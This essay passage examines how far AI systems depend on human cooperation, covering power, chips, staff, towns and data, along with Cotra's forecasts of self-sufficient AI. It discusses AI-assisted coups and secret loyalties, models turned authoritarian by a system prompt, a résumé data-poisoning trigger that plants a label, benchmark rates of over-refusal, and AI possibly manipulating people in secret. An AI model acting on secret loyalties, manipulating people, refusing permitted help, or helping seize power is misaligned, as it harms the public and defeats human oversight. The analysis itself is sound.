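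This bases a rule for designing AI on the theory that rulers depend on the ruled. Under the constitution, Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone gains it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the person acts openly. Claude may decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but should not resist human oversight through deception or sabotage.

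In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues rely less on the model's judgement of legitimacy. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their users order them to. They warn about "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their users but not to the law. The danger is greatest in government, because an official who obeys an illegal order may go to prison, whereas a machine has no such reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights.

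Their rule would work only as well as the law it enforced. A law-following system might have refused to calculate Robodebt's false debts if it had recognised that averaging was unlawful, but it would have collected Britain's poll tax, which was lawful. A ruler who controlled parliament could also make his orders legal before giving them. Anthropic's test would cover more of these cases, but it leaves more to the model's judgement.

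AI that refuses too readily can harm people who resist unjust power. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 versions of AI models for help evading rules that were absurd, unjust or set by an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75% of the requests. In most cases, they discussed the reasons for disregarding the rule but still declined to help. In *PowerBench*, models refused only 41% of requests to take power from a whole society. The two tests used different requests, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they give little reason to assume that a model's refusals will favour the weaker side.

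The people who train and deploy a model also decide much of what it refuses. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian "system prompt", a standing instruction that whoever deploys a model can write, made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views without retraining. The American and Chinese models tested in *PowerBench* showed no sign of favouring their developers' own countries, which is slightly more reassuring, but this is weak evidence of how a model would behave if a government had demanded its loyalty.

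Anthropic's constitution applies only to its general-access models, and the company says some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A developer whose public model refuses to help with a coup could therefore give an army a model that would help. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, have independent experts check it for secret loyalties, and prevent any single person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, so it wants them in place before AI can meaningfully assist a coup.

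## What AI-run systems still need from people

A ruler whose AI obeyed every order would still need people to keep it running. AI models run on chips in data centres, which need power, cooling and repair. People also have to make the chips, approve the buildings, supply the training data and pay the bills. All of these people could refuse, but some refusals would matter within days and others only after years.

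| What AI systems need | Who could withhold it | When a refusal would matter | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power workers, fuel suppliers, regulators | Within days | Private power plants |
| Construction and repair | Builders, electricians, technicians | Weeks to months for repairs, longer for new buildings | Other contractors, spare machines, perhaps robots |
| Chips | Factory staff and equipment makers | Months for growth, years for existing computers | Other factories, though few can make the best chips |
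| Land and permits | Councils, state governments, voters | Years, because existing sites keep running | Other towns or countries |
| Research staff | Researchers and engineers | Weeks for new models, much longer for existing ones | New recruits, rival companies, AI agents |
| Data | Users, publishers, paid annotators | At the next round of training | Old copies, purchased data, text written by AI |
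| Customers | People, companies, governments | Months, or longer if investors cover the losses | Other customers, state funding |
| Legal recognition of contracts and property | Courts, land registries, banks | At the next dispute or blocked payment | Payment in advance, another country's courts |

Electricity is the most urgent need, because backup generators usually hold only enough fuel for roughly a day or two. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) describes technology companies building their own power plants, mostly gas-fired. These plants make a company less dependent on the grid, but it still needs a gas supply and people to maintain the turbines.

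AI-run systems still need people to repair their hardware, though repairs can wait a little. When Meta trained a large model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but people still had to replace broken parts.

An AI system depends on people for legal recognition. It cannot own land or sign a lease, so a company does this for it and relies on the courts to enforce the agreement. If the courts stopped enforcing leases, a landlord could keep the rent and lock the company out.

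### AI that would need nobody

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, described a point at which none of these refusals would matter. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes the AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them. It would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build new data centres. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

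Even AI that could do all this would depend on people while they still did the work. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes an AI system that could run power plants but whose owners still leave that work to people. If everyone died, the system might not get robots into place before the grid failed. A government or trade union could therefore preserve some leverage by keeping people in such jobs. Cotra doubts this would last, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can.

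In another post on Planned Obsolescence, she defined milestones that any sector of the economy could reach:

- Adequacy is the first point at which machines could produce anything at all without people. In farming today, removing everyone would cut output by 100%, however good the tractors are.
- Parity is the first point at which removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people.
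- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would increase output. Chess is already like this, since a human adviser only slows a computer down.

A hypothetical chip factory makes 1,000 wafers a day. If it could make 20 without its staff, it would have reached adequacy, but a strike would still cut output by 98%. If it could make 600 without its staff and only 300 without its AI, it would be past parity, and a strike would cut output by 40%. Workers would therefore keep most of their bargaining power at adequacy, although they could no longer stop production completely.

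Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, power and everything else that AI runs on. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks progress would probably stop within weeks if AI agents replaced every AI researcher today. But it would be hard to tell when agents became able to sustain progress, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely do it.

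### Ten years or fifty

Cotra defended her forecast against the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagreed first about robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra thinks these are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week to replace a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying.

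Lee also argued from experience. Six years earlier he had seen small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well, and the company behind them has grown a great deal, but they are still not everywhere. Self-driving cars provide evidence for both sides. They mostly needed better software, as Cotra believes humanoid robots do. But Lee pointed out that Waymo's software was handling 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. He expects that most taxis won't be driverless for years.

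Lee and Cotra's second disagreement was about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that AI companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cannot make chips fast enough for them. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

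Even if the robots worked well, companies would have to build them, and Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, stress that robots are physical objects. As a rough calculation, if factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, there would be about 20 million after ten more years, provided none wore out. That might be enough, since robots can work at night and simpler machines would do much of the work, but it leaves little room for delay. Cotra also considers whether very advanced AI could avoid this problem by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Such machines would make Lee's evidence about robots much less relevant, but there is even less evidence that they would work.

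Lee's examples seem a better guide to how quickly machines spread through the economy, though Cotra may be right that AI companies will be in more of a hurry than a lunch-delivery business. Even her forecast leaves a substantial chance that AI will still need people in 2036.

### How few people would be enough

Cotra thinks weaker milestones will probably matter more for policy than complete self-sufficiency. She would like researchers to work out how many people it takes to sustain today's AI systems, and then track that number as it falls. She guesses it is now tens of millions. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of people who were coerced or had changed sides might be enough to keep AI running against everyone else's wishes.

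The skills of those people matter too. Cotra asked Lee about a thousand unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces, with an AI system telling them what to do. Lee thought AI could direct people like this at least a decade before robots could replace them, but that far more than a thousand workers would be needed. Even when a machine does 99% of a job, someone has to be there to do the rest. A mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables.

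If the AI supplied the knowledge, its owners could replace a striking worker with almost anyone physically able to do the job. The system would depend on human labour as much as before, but each worker would have much less leverage than a TSMC engineer has today.

### Letters and walkouts by staff

AI researchers have skills that are hard to replace, and in July 2026 many of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories did not threaten to stop work, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause.

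*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the idea of pacing development, while Meta declined to comment. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the two companies' support was hardly a concession forced by their staff. The signatories also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder cites a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

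The statement explains why a walkout at one company might achieve little. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, so its rivals would probably carry on. Staff at several companies would have to act together, and they would need to know who else was willing. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another company, said he had signed the statement partly because it helped create common knowledge about the possible need to coordinate.

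Threats to leave have worked before. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat credible and easy to carry out. Altman returned within days. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and a few resigned. Google let the contract expire, but other companies continued the work.

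### Towns that refuse data centres

Local opposition to data centres has stopped much more than the staff letter did. In February 2026, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room built for 80. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously to remove a proposed data centre from its plans, less than two weeks after residents learned of it. The research group Data Center Watch counted 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year.

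Later estimates disagree about how much opponents have stopped. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites an estimate that opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped another four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) cites the news site Heatmap's figure of about $130 billion for the same quarter. Both totals are uncertain because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026.

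That November, voters also decided 40 of 41 local measures in ten states in favour of new limits or requirements on data centres, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of these measures restrict data centres without banning them, for example by capping a site's electricity use at 25 megawatts. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). One campaign group, cited in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), claimed that the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to one.

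These refusals mainly affect growth. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and The National Law Review points out that limits on new data centres can make existing ones more valuable. A town that votes against a new data centre may therefore help the owner of an existing one charge higher rents.

Most opponents are also objecting to electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of land rather than to AI, so a company that paid for its own power lines might win some of them over. Secrecy makes the opposition worse. Tom's Hardware describes a project that used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months before low water pressure alerted the neighbours. Their anger is some evidence that secrecy weakens cooperation, but the low pressure would have annoyed them anyway.

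### What users and their data can do

Users can leave an AI company more easily than towns can block one, but they can usually switch to a similar service. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Pledges don't show how many people actually leave, and anyone who moves to another chatbot still supports the AI industry.

Withholding data is harder because companies often already have it. In May 2024, the programming website Stack Overflow agreed to supply its contents to OpenAI. Some contributors deleted or altered their answers in protest, but the site restored the answers and suspended several of their accounts.

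Changing data before a company trains on it may work better. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), using 29,783 résumés from a freelancing website. They trained a small language model to label each résumé with up to ten skills, such as web development. In a random subset of the training résumés, they inserted a rarely used dash every 20 words and added a chosen label. Altering fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés (under 0.5%) was enough to make the model consistently apply that label to new résumés with the dash.

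Their theory explains why so few were needed. Let α be the share of people who join, ξ the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark, and Δ how much less likely the desired label is than the most likely one, in the worst case. Against a perfect classifier, the group succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × Δ × ξ

Suppose 1% of people join and Δ is 1, its highest value. If one ordinary résumé in 1,000 contains the mark, the group succeeds at least 90% of the time. If only one in 10,000 does, it succeeds at least 99% of the time. The group only has to outnumber the people who use the same mark by accident.

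In practice, freelancers may not control the labels. When the researchers altered only the text of résumés that already had the desired label, the group needed about 10% of those résumés, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the group could not reliably make that label the model's first choice. The method leaves résumés without the dash largely unaffected, so it helps people steer a system but would not shut it down. The model was also far smaller than today's leading AI models.

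Newer work has found further difficulties. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when a second group pursued its own goal. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues showed in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) how each group can calculate limits on its influence while knowing only part of what the others are doing. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines differential privacy, a technique companies can use in training to protect privacy by limiting how much any one person's data can affect a model. The technique also makes a small group's changes less effective.

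People may not join if they can benefit without joining. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, people who join get the benefit S minus the burden of joining, c, while people who stay out get a fraction γ of S. Joining is worthwhile only if S is greater than c ÷ (1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and people who stay out get half the benefit, S has to exceed 0.4. If they get 90%, S has to exceed 2, which is impossible when S is a success rate, since that can't be more than 1.

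### Work without consent

People can do the work a system depends on without agreeing to what the system does. Its owners can pay them, or force them to work, as the Soviet government did at Vorkuta. Both are easier with a small workforce, as with oil workers. The same wage budget would pay each worker 10,000 times as much if it were split among a thousand people instead of ten million.

Other workers may not know what they are supporting. A technician who replaces a power supply usually cannot tell whether the computers hold hospital records or a police watch list. She might refuse to do the work if she knew it supported a watch list, so the owner has a reason not to tell her. Cotra has suggested that AI systems could also manipulate or coerce people into building what the systems need, perhaps in secret.

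Owners can also exploit divisions between the people they need. A developer looking for one site can approach ten towns. If each town independently has a 75% chance of refusing, there is still a 94% chance that at least one will accept. Towns do better when a state acts for all of them, although the developer can still try another state. In July 2026, for example, New York's governor paused state permits for data centres drawing 50 megawatts or more.
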